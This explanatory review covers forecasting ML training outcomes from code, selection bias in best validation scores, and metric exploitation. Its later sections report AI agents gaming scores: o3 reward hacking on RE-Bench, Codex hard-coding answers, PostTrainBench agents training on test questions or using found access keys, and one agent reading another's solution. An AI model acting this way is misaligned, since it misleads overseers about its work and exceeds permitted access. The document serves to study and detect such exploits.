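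A weak forecast can be useful inside an agent's loop. The team's agent, ForeAgent, proposes ten improvements to the current program, compares them without running them, and then runs only the one it predicts will do best. It acts on a comparison only if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.7, because the model was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. In 12-hour trials on five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time AIDE needed, and its average standing against human competitors was 6% higher. The speedup is more convincing than the higher standing. On the task of telling icebergs from ships, for instance, ForeAgent beat 53% of competitors and AIDE beat 48%, but each agent's results varied by 13 to 16 percentage points between runs.

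ForeAgent makes many such choices and then runs what it picked, so a small advantage adds up and mistakes soon show up. Being right 61% of the time is a weak basis for a single decision about whether to use a week of GPU time on one script.

### Whether 72.2% is a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues treat 72.2% as the upper limit on how accurately results can be predicted from code. They cite Rice's theorem to argue that static prediction cannot outperform running the program, and they infer that any accuracy above 72.2% would come from fitting noise.

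The theorem concerns checkers that must be right about every possible program, and it contains no probabilities. It therefore cannot imply a limit, such as 72.2% or 95%, on how often a reader will be right about the programs that agents write.

The validation scores from running both programs can also be misleading about which has the better test score, and someone reading the code may notice this. Suppose one version of the cancellation script accidentally trains on its validation rows and reports 97% accuracy, while a correct version reports 88%. Someone who only compares the scores will choose the faulty version, but a reader who notices the mistake will choose the correct one, which probably has the better test score.

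Some results from ForeAgent are consistent with this. Its attempts to improve a program raised the test score in 53.5% of cases, compared with 30.4% for AIDE. But ForeAgent picks each change from ten proposals, while AIDE has only one to run, so the wider choice could explain the difference even if ForeAgent is no better at spotting misleading validation scores. The 72.2% figure is best read as the accuracy of one method, comparing validation scores, on one collection of programs, and a reader who has both the code and the scores might do better.

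### Predicting what a program will print

An agent can't tell what to fix from a preference between two programs. *MLE-World* describes a model that predicts the text a program would print, including error messages, the training log and the validation score. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 logged runs of agent-written programs from 17 MLE-bench tasks. Of these runs, 52% crashed and 7% timed out.

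The test used 1,700 other programs, 100 from each task, after a check for exact and near duplicates. Another language model judged whether the predicted output matched the real one. Two crashes counted as a match if both logs would lead a programmer to the same repair, and two successful runs counted as a match if their main results were within 15% of each other. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 trial cases.

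By this measure, the small model predicted 77.9% of the programs correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model given the same description but not the special training, predicted 41.1% correctly. The comparison tests experience as much as reading ability, because the small model had seen thousands of runs on each of these tasks and DeepSeek had seen none. But looking up past cases was not enough to match the small model, since copying the output of the most similar program in the training data gave the right answer only 28.0% of the time.

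The small model predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one. Simple alternatives did much better here than on other predictions. A method that ignores the program and always guesses the typical score for the task and the stage of the agent's work came within 5% in 55.2% of cases.

A margin of 5% is also generous. If a network's real accuracy is 0.90, any prediction from 0.855 to 0.945 counts as correct. Most of the 200 networks in the cancellation example might fall inside that range. The company could use such a forecast to plan around a rough level of accuracy, but not to decide which version of the script to keep.

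### Which failures show in the code

For crashes, the table shows how often each model named the right type of error or correctly predicted that there would be none.

| What happened | Typical cause | Programs | Trained small model | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Text that is not valid Python | 161 | 100.0% | 66.5% |
| Name error | A variable that the program never defined | 115 | 98.3% | 90.4% |
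| Key error | A column or entry that doesn't exist | 86 | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| Value error | Data with the wrong shape or content | 230 | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| Index error | A position beyond the end of a list | 26 | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Timeout or interruption | Too much work for the time limit | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% |
| No error | | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% |

Syntax errors are visible in the code, and finding them doesn't require a language model because Python's own parser reports them in a fraction of a second without running anything. Key and value errors often depend on the data, so a reader has to know which columns exist and what they contain. To predict a timeout, the reader has to estimate the running time from the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes. Timeouts are also among the most wasteful failures, because the program uses all its allotted time before anyone learns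 that it was too slow.

The researchers then measured how much of the benefit came from avoiding crashes and how much from recognising good programs. They took 153 points from recorded agent runs, generated four candidate programs at each, and ran all of them. Choosing a candidate at random gave a valid submission 26.1% of the time and an average leaderboard percentile of 10.9, counting invalid submissions as zero. Choosing at random from only the candidates that the model predicted would run and produce a score raised these figures to 41.9% and 16.4.

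Picking the candidate with the best predicted score from those that passed the first screen added only another 0.7 percentile points (standard error 0.8). One reason is that no candidate passed the screen in 80 of the 153 cases, so there was nothing to rank. But even running all four candidates and taking the best real validation score brought the average only to 19.8. In this experiment, most of the available gain came from avoiding programs that fail.

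Over complete 12-hour searches, agents that used the predictions reached average percentiles between 47.1 and 52.1, compared with 45.4 for plain AIDE. The standard error for plain AIDE was 4.8, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Skipping real runs when the model's confidence was high cut execution time by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality.

All of these results are for tasks that were in the model's training data. *MLE-World* also includes a smaller test on 300 programs from three tasks that were not, and the share of correct outputs fell to 53.3%. DeepSeek scored 42.1% on the same programs but was slightly better at naming the type of error. Most of these programs failed, so the test mainly shows that some knowledge of crashes carries over to new tasks, and it gives much less evidence about predicting the scores of programs that work. An organisation that has logged thousands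 of runs on its own data could perhaps train a useful forecaster for that data, but a reviewer seeing a dataset for the first time is in a situation closer to the smaller test.

### Experts against a trained model

There is much less evidence about human readers. Zheng and colleagues give only one case, from a task on rating questions and answers. The people expected a complex neural network to beat a simpler method based on decision trees. The language model correctly chose the simpler method because the dataset had only about 5,500 examples. One case can illustrate a bias towards complexity, but it can't establish how common that bias is.

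Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested predictions on a related problem in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks, given a description of each with the results removed. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. Most had published on their topic, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair.

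The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as a coin toss. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, and it was right for 64.4%. Taking only the most accurate expert on each topic gave 60.0%, but the team chose those experts by their results on the same pairs, which inflates the figure.

The study used only 45 pairs, so the percentages correspond to 22 correct answers for the experts and 29 for the trained model. With so few pairs, the experts' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The study is good evidence that experts find this difficult, but weaker evidence about how much more accurate the model is.

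The evidence from larger samples is stronger. The model was right on 77.0% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Wen and colleagues also checked whether it relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference to its accuracy, and so did whether the newer idea won, but the model slightly preferred longer descriptions. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it was right 21 times (63.6%).

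### Forecasts outside the training field

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with a much smaller model and 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training.

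The baseline for guessing is different for these percentages than for the earlier ones. Both research teams asked each model twice, once with the two ideas in each order, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed at random but kept the same answer in both orders would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe ordinary models with accuracies around 50% as no better than guessing, but some of those models may have been better than chance and lost points for inconsistency.

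Predictions were more accurate when the two ideas' results were further apart. Mule and colleagues grouped pairs of ideas by the gap between their leaderboard results, and their model was right for 70.9% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and 85.6% of pairs about two apart. An agent that changes one thing at a time will often produce versions whose results are closer than those in either group, so a reviewer would find it harder to predict which version is better.

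The trained model's advantage also depended on the field. All the training pairs came from NLP. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. A version that first wrote out its reasoning reached 49.1% on these pairs. On the test set from Wen and colleagues, it reached 67.5%, compared with 77.0% for their own trained model.

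Mule and colleagues found that this version's written explanations shrank during training and became superficial. For example, the model might prefer an idea for being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Its forecasts nevertheless remained fairly accurate, so a reviewer using such a model shouldn't treat the explanation that accompanies a forecast as an analysis of the program.

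None of these four papers measures how accurately people predict results from training code. The 48.9% from the expert study is a poor substitute. Those experts had only a description of each idea, whereas a code reviewer can see the exact procedure and may know the data well. But the experts were answering a clear question about ideas in their own specialty, and a reviewer often has neither advantage.

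### What counts as a correct forecast

All of these experiments count a forecast as correct if it matches a score, a ranking or a printed result. They are therefore relevant to whether a reviewer can tell if a program will run and do well. They don't test whether a reader would notice that a program reads files it shouldn't open or tampers with its own evaluator.

In some cases the scoring could reward a reader for favoring a flawed program. Zheng and colleagues' tasks include the pizza competition, in which a username field gives away the answer. If a program exploited that field and won on the test set, the scoring would count a forecast in its favor as correct, but a reviewer who wanted a program that actually predicts generosity should reject it.

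*MLE-World* comes slightly closer to the reviewer's problem because its instructions tell the model to leave the validation score blank if the program computes it improperly, for example on its training data. But the 78.1% accuracy for validation scores covers only programs with a numeric score to compare against, so it doesn't measure how often the model detects an invalid evaluation.

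## Why the best score a search finds is too high

A search can compute every validation score correctly and still report a best score that is too high. Each score depends partly on luck, because the validation rows are only a sample and some samples suit a particular model. A search that keeps the highest of many scores therefore tends to keep a lucky one. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

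### Two hundred equally good settings

Suppose all 200 settings in the cancellation script produce networks that are right about exactly 80% of customers in the long run. On 1,000 validation customers, each network's score varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. About two-thirds of the networks score between 78.7% and 81.3%, but the script reports only the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ such scores exceeds the true value, on average, by at most

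$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

The proof is short. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the errors and $M$ the largest of them. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[e^{tX_i}\big] = n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives $E[M] \le (\ln n)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

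For 200 settings, this ceiling is 4.1 points. If the errors are independent, the average excess is about $2.75\sigma$, or 3.5 points, so the script reports an accuracy of about 83.5% for a network that will be correct for about 80% of new customers.

| Networks compared, all truly 80% accurate | Expected best score, 1,000 rows | Ceiling, 1,000 rows | Expected best score, 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
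| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 82.7% | 81.0% |
| 200 | 83.5% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| 10,000 | 84.9% | 85.4% | 82.4% |

The winning score is too high only because the script picked the highest of 200 scores. Each score is a fair estimate for its own network, and the line that takes the maximum works as intended. A reviewer could therefore check all 60 lines, find no bug, and still approve a script that overstates its result by 3.5 points.

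### Shared rows and real differences

The ceiling holds even if the networks' errors aren't independent, but the 83.5% figure assumes they are. Two networks that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes would disagree about 32% of customers. Networks trained on the same 8,000 records usually disagree much less, because a customer who is hard for one network is hard for most of them. If any two networks disagree about only 8% of customers, the best score exceeds 80% by half as much, at about 81.7%.

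*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) relies on the same effect to choose between candidate edits to a language model. If all candidates are scored on the same validation prompts, the difference between two scores can vary far less than either score. An unusually easy validation set raises every score, so the reported score is higher but the chosen edit is the same.

The settings in a real search also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the noise. If the errors are independent, the winner scores about 84.9%, but its true accuracy is about 82.5%. Half of its apparent lead over the average setting is real, so choosing the setting with the highest score is still better than choosing one at random.

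A search can sometimes do harm by picking a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often this happens and found that the effect was usually mild. In about 10% of cases, however, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

### What a reader can estimate before the run

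The number of trials is in the code, and the number of validation rows is in the code or the data file. A reviewer doesn't know the accuracy yet, but $\sigma$ is largest when accuracy is 50%, so for $n$ trials and $m$ rows the average bias can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2m}}$$

whatever the accuracy turns out to be. For 200 trials and 1,000 rows this is 5.1 points. If the company's current model is 82% accurate on new customers and the script reports 84%, the reviewer knows that luck alone could explain the improvement.

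The reviewer cannot tell from the code which setting will benefit, because that depends on which 1,000 customers end up in the validation set and how well each network happens to perform on them.

### How the outer loop adds to the bias

An agent that writes 50 versions of the script compares 10,000 networks on the same 1,000 customers. If the networks were all equally good and their scores were independent, the expected best score would rise from 83.5% for one version to 84.9% for all 50. The increase is only 1.4 points because the logarithm of the number of trials grows slowly.

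This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes the 10,000 candidates were chosen before anyone saw a score. The agent writes version 31 after reading the results of the first 30, so information about the validation customers gradually gets into the code. In an extreme case, a program could submit 1,000 predictions, flip one at a time, and keep each flip that raises the accuracy. After 1,000 attempts it would score 100% without having learned anything about customers. An agent that tries sensible changes to a training script is less extreme, but it also keeps changes partly because they happen to suit the validation rows.

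Luck can also misdirect the search. If version 12 scores 3 points too high, it becomes the standard that later versions have to beat. The agent then builds on version 12 and discards a version that is truly 2 points better, unless luck raises its score too.

### Choosing by validation score and by test score

Toledo and colleagues measured how much this hurts results on MLE-bench in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They ran four agents on the 22 easier competitions for 24 hours each, using the language model DeepSeek R1. The agents scored their programs by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, tests on each part after training on the other four, and averages the five results.

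After each search, the researchers looked up the test scores of all the programs the agent had written. The agents won medals in 40% to 47% of attempts when they submitted the program with the best validation score. Submitting the program with the best test score instead would have raised that rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent.

They also let the agents use test scores throughout the search. This raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search and 12.4 for evolutionary search, about as much as changing only the final choice did. The two greedy agents gained 15 and 16.6 points, a little over 60% of which came from changing the final choice. Greedy search always builds on the solution with the best score so far, so a misleading score probably harms it more during the search.

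More time didn't solve the problem. AIDE's validation scores kept improving over the 24 hours, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In runs of 90 hours, the tree-search agent got worse after about 50 hours. The team's greedy agent also declined after peaking at a medal rate of about 53%.

The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what a better selection rule could gain, because the highest test score among many programs is partly luck. If the company picked the network with the highest score on its 1,000 hidden customers, it would seem to gain 3.5 points, even though all 200 networks are equally good. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) calls this kind of comparison a multiple-comparisons trap. In its puzzle experiments, two-thirds of the programs that a search had marked valid failed when the answer options were reordered. The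 paper therefore samples every program's answer a second time and counts a success only if both answers are correct. Toledo and colleagues made no such correction.

### Fixed splits that the agent cannot see

A team that included several of the same researchers later argued in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) that much of the decline came from how agents measured their own programs. Each program in the earlier systems split the data in its own way and reported its own score. A program could win because it had drawn an easy split, or because a bug in its evaluation code produced a perfect score.

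Their agent separates the work as follows:

1. Before the search, the system divides the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program gets the same division.
2. The agent sees the labels of the training data only. A separate container runs each finished program and returns one score.
3. When time runs out, the system chooses the final program by its score on the last 10%, which has played no part in the search.

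The researchers tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions, running each three times with eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The figures are average leaderboard percentiles.

| Evaluation | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Programs report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed splits, the agent kept improving for three days. Choosing the final program by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier 9 to 13 points, which were medal rates for a different model on different competitions. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) used the same protocol and also found the gap extremely narrow. It had GPT-5 and a smaller model read the code of the leading programs and pick one. Both did better than a random choice, but neither beat choosing the program with the best validation score, and both did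 worse as the number of programs grew.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the validation data. Their best evidence is that test results kept rising even when they chose the final program with the same 10% that had guided the search. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, the programs chosen this way should have become steadily worse. Choosing with the separate final set instead made little difference.

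This fits the calculation for shared rows. When each program draws its own split, the programs' errors are closer to independent, and a program can win because of a lucky draw. With a fixed split, much of the luck is shared by all candidates, so it cancels out when they are compared. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fixing the split and how much from no longer letting the agent's programs do the scoring.

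### When shared test sets hold up

Results on public test sets that researchers have reused for years are mostly not badly inflated, although theory suggests they should be. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which a public leaderboard shows scores during the contest and separate data decide the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public scores. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was clearly lower on the new photographs, but models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too.

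Chan and colleagues found that some Kaggle entries had overfitted to the public leaderboard, so MLE-bench compares agents with the private leaderboard.

Bertran and colleagues then tested Claude agents on eight tasks, including census data, photographs and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds per task. The validation scores stayed close to scores on data that the agents never saw. The researchers suspected that successful strategies can be described in very few words, which leaves little room for details of the validation set. To check, they had a language model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), then gave the prompt to a new agent that had the training data but no validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model scored at least as well as the original, or within 5% of it.

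The theory behind this is that a short description can specify only a limited number of models. If $N$ candidates are on a list that doesn't depend on the validation data, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the scores of all of them lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of their true values. For 200 settings, 1,000 rows and 95% confidence, this is 6.7 points. For every possible 32-token prompt the formula gives a very loose guarantee, about 20 points even with 5,000 rows and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so the argument rests mainly on the experiment.

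The validation sets in these tasks were also large, with at least 5,000 examples each. With 5,000 rows and 50 independent candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score would be too high by only about 1.3 points on average. The cancellation script has a fifth as many rows. An outside system also held the validation data and computed the scores, as on Kaggle's leaderboard and in *AIRA2*, while the AIDE-style agents that showed the large gaps wrote programs that computed their own scores. The reassuring results are therefore weak evidence that the best score is reliable when a script splits and scores a small dataset itself.

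### Remedies and their costs

The company's 1,000 hidden customers are a final test set. Testing the chosen network on them once gives a fair estimate of its accuracy, to within about 2.5 points either way, but nobody can train on those records. If the company dislikes the result, sends the agent back to work and tests again, the estimate is no longer fair, because the hidden customers have become another validation set.

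In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly modify software that recognises Quran verses in speech transcripts, keeping each change only if it improved the score. Without a held-out test, OpenAI's Codex had about a tenth of Claude Code's error, largely because it memorised answers. Codex's lead disappeared after the researchers added a held-out test, told both agents about it, and made other changes that limited what the agents could see. Because the study had three runs per agent and changed several things at once, it doesn't show that the held-out test alone removed the lead.

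Five-fold cross-validation uses each of the 9,000 available customers for validation once. If the errors are independent, this reduces the expected bias for 200 equally good settings from 3.5 points to about 1.2, but the script has to train 1,000 networks instead of 200. Toledo and colleagues' agents used cross-validation and still showed a large gap, so it does not eliminate the problem.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) mentions another proposal, drawing a new split for every setting, but says the field has no agreed solution. This proposal seems to conflict with the fixed splits in *AIRA2*. New splits keep a search from adapting to one set of rows, while fixed splits make comparisons between candidates less noisy. Which effect matters more probably depends on the size of the dataset and the length of the search.

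Dwork and colleagues (2015) designed the reusable holdout, a procedure that answers many questions about the same held-back data while limiting what the answers reveal about it. For each model, it compares accuracy on the training data with accuracy on the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the owner needs new data. The noise hides small improvements. An agent that trains large neural networks could also use up the budget quickly, because such networks often do much better on their training data than on new data.

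The loop can discard any change that raises the score by less than a set amount. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard on this principle, the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues tried a simpler version without a minimum gain, in which the agent learns only whether its model beat the best so far. The agents did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Limiting the agent to 50 attempts and seven improvements let the researchers calculate a guaranteed margin of error of 0.6 to 2.5 points for each classification result.

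Requiring a minimum gain makes the loop miss real improvements. If two networks disagree on 8% of the 1,000 validation customers, chance alone moves the difference between their scores by about 0.9 points. The table shows how often the loop would keep the newer network in that case.

| Rule | No real improvement | Real improvement of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | about 50% | about 87% |
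| Keep only gains above 1.8 points | about 2% | about 19% |

The stricter rule stops nearly all the useless changes, but it also discards four out of five real one-point improvements. A larger validation set would allow a lower threshold but leave fewer rows for training.

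## When the loop maximises the wrong thing

Larger validation sets and stricter rules for keeping a change make the score more accurate, but they don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 validation customers cancelled. A network that predicts nobody will cancel is correct for 92% of customers. The cancellation script can easily produce such a network, because a very strong penalty on large weights makes a network give nearly the same answer for every customer. Another network finds 60 of the 80 cancellations but also raises 100 false alarms, so it is correct for only 88%. The script saves the first network, even though it is useless to the company.

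Metric exploitation can happen in two ways. In one, the agent writes code that games the evaluator, such as a version of the script with the validation answers copied into a lookup table, which a reader may spot. In the other, the code contains no such trick, but the search finds a loophole in the score when it runs, as with the strong penalty. The exploit isn't visible in the script because no line explicitly makes the network ignore the differences between customers.

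The lookup table fails the company's hidden test because it has no answers for the 1,000 new customers. The test doesn't expose the network that predicts that nobody cancels, because that network will be right about roughly 92% of those customers too.

### Agents that write the exploit

Some of the best-known counts of metric exploitation come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses the common name "reward hacking". METR ran o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, on the research tasks of RE-Bench and read the runs with suspiciously high scores. When it found an exploit, it read every run on that task. This turned up many more cases, because many attempts to exploit the metric had failed and so had not produced high scores.

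METR counted exploits in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, or about 30%. They occurred in all 21 runs on one task, 12 of 28 on a second and 6 of 24 on a third. On HCAST, METR's broader collection of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. The rates may differ because agents on RE-Bench could see the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the agents ran in a different framework. METR thinks it may have missed a significant number of cases.

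Most of these exploits were easy to recognise. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and its submission looked up the answer the grader had already computed for comparison. The comments in the code described the shortcut. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, it answered no every time.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference when METR tried four additional instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. The model still planned an exploit in most runs. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found exploits in all ten runs with o3, but in only three of ten after a change to the instructions. Newer models may respond better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents based on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely exploited the score when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

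### Memorised answers in the Quran study

The agents that Askarbekuly and colleagues ran on Quran recitations had no such prohibition. Each agent had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever ran out first, to write a program that recognised the verses in a transcript and marked where each began and ended. The data were 258 recordings from a real app, and in the first study the agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with.

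| Three runs per agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per run, first study | 12–13 | 16–30 |
| Lines of code | 202–341 | 387–486 |
| Verse numbers written into the code | 0 | 19–41 |
| Average error on visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Average error on hidden recordings, second study | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last row leaves out a part of the score that depended on only two recordings, so it isn't on quite the same scale as the row above.

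All six programs in the first study used the same general method. Claude Code stopped when it found no more improvements, and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex kept going. It was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, and gained the rest of its lead by adding special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs matched a particular garbled transcript directly to the right verse. The instructions didn't forbid this, and the failure report agents received after each experiment included the correct verse numbers.

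A reviewer could have found these answers quite easily. Verse numbers in this dataset have six digits, so Askarbekuly and colleagues counted them with a short script. The count includes some legitimate constants, such as the boundaries between chapters, but Claude Code's programs still had none. A reviewer who didn't know what a verse number looked like might have thought the longer programs were more thorough.

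Memorised answers make the score unreliable, but the rest of the program may still be good. In the second study, which used hidden recordings and left the correct answers out of the failure reports, Codex wrote no verse numbers into its code. Its programs recognised and split verses in the hidden recordings more accurately than Claude Code's, although the researchers had expected Codex's method to transfer badly. However, one Codex program mistook a recording without any recitation for a recitation, and that single mistake gave Codex the worse average on the full score. The researchers call Claude Code a generaliser and Codex a metric-maximiser, but apply the labels only to these runs.

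The agents also used information that the researchers hadn't meant to provide. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. None of this would have been visible in an agent's submitted program. The researchers discarded the affected runs of the second study and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project with no history.

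### Training on the test

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the program under review trains a language model. An agent gets a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and ten hours on one GPU to make it do well on a particular benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. Some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission.

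The agents have since improved. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol brought one base model to an average of 36.5%, against 44.8% for the developer's own version. On a test of calling software tools, it reached 93.5%, against 84.0% for the developer's version. Focused training, which the task allows, can produce a result like this, but so can training on the test questions. A reviewer can't tell from the score alone which happened.

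The three breaches in *PostTrainBench* usually leave a trace in the code, such as a file name, a download address or a key, so a reader with a list of what is off limits can recognise them. Other cases are harder to recognise. Li and colleagues describe how the benchmark's organisers had to re-examine their leaderboard after agents built training data around the held-out questions. A script that trains on such data may never open the test file, because the copying happened earlier, when the agent put the data together.

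People can also disagree about what counts as an exploit. In a contest to train a small language model to a target error as fast as possible, METR saw agents freeze weights or stop training the moment they reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from legitimate ones. A code reviewer without the maintainer's expertise could understand every line and still not know whether to object.

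Li and colleagues assembled 169 recorded research runs to measure how well language models find exploits in an agent's history. In 41 runs the agent had exploited the score on its own, and in the other 128 a model had inserted an exploit afterwards. Half of the runs had more than 264 commands, and typically only one was part of the exploit. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the exploit commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of an exploit. Every run contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly flag a run without one.

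### Searches that find the loophole

Long before agents did, people unintentionally wrote programs that exploited their scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from over 50 researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, which copy the candidate solutions with the best scores and change the copies at random. The researchers had usually written the algorithms themselves and knew exactly how they worked, but the results still surprised them. The stories are the best of 90 submissions, so they don't show how common such surprises are.

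In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further.

A reviewer could have quickly worked out beforehand how well a creature would score if it never took a step. If a uniform tower 20 metres high tips over without sliding, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, averaging one metre per second over the ten seconds. A taller tower scores higher. Sims closed the loophole by letting the creatures settle before the measurement began.

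The second story is about GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, candidates scored well if their output was close to the correct output stored in text files. Some candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct output, and the evaluator gave full marks when it had nothing to compare.

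It would have helped here to ask which files a candidate could delete and what score the evaluator returned if a file was missing. A reviewer could have answered both questions by reading the code. GenProg makes its changes blindly, so it could delete the file without understanding the evaluator or intending to cheat. The search only had to try the deletion once and receive a high score.

These questions are much easier to think of once you know what happened. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was. A reviewer reading a new script doesn't know which of many possible questions will matter.

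### An audit of research graders

Loopholes like this are common in the tasks people now give research agents. Li and colleagues audited the graders of 12 such tasks and found a way to exploit every one. The table shows six of the tasks. Its last column, which isn't from the audit, gives a judgement of whether an honest search could end up using the same loophole without anyone writing an exploit.

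| Task | What also scores well | Reachable by an honest search? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward | Standing still, for about 1,000 points | Yes, standing is easier to learn than hopping |
| Predict the next frames of a video | A blurred or nearly black picture | Yes, ordinary training moves towards it |
| Learn new image classes without forgetting old ones | Leaving the pretrained network frozen | Yes, if the search includes tiny learning rates |
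| Adapt a search engine to unfamiliar queries | Not adapting it | Yes, for the same reason |
| Teach an image generator a concept from 15 pictures | Near-copies of the 15 pictures | Yes, if the search includes long training |
| Make a language model answer requests faster | Returning made-up text | No, someone has to write the fake model |

The video task shows how an apparently reasonable score can prefer a useless answer. The videos show digits moving on a black background, and the score depends on the squared error of each pixel. Suppose a pixel is white (1) with probability $p$ and black (0) otherwise, and the model can't tell exactly where the digit will be. A model that always predicts the same grey value $c$ has an expected error of

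$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

This is smallest at $c = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$. If a model draws a sharp digit in the wrong place, its white pixels match the real ones only by chance. Its error is then $2p(1-p)$, the probability that one pixel is white and the other is black.

| Prediction, with 10% white pixels | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Even grey | 0.09 |
| All black | 0.10 |
| Sharp digit in the wrong place | 0.18 |

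An entirely black picture therefore has a much lower squared error than a realistic but misplaced digit. Li and colleagues saw this in a saved model called ZeroPredictor. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the line that computes the squared error, which is one of the most common lines in machine learning.

In at least five of the 12 tasks, the loophole is some form of doing nothing. The first four rows of the table are examples, and in a fifth task, recognising text in pictures, the model can improve its score by outputting no text. A reviewer can test for this without training anything, by running the evaluator on an empty answer or an unchanged model.

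Li and colleagues found these loopholes by examining the graders, which is encouraging for reviewers. But they list only one task-specific exploit per task, and nobody knows how many others they missed. The audit also doesn't measure how often agents use the exploits available to them.

### Why exploitation grows as a search goes on

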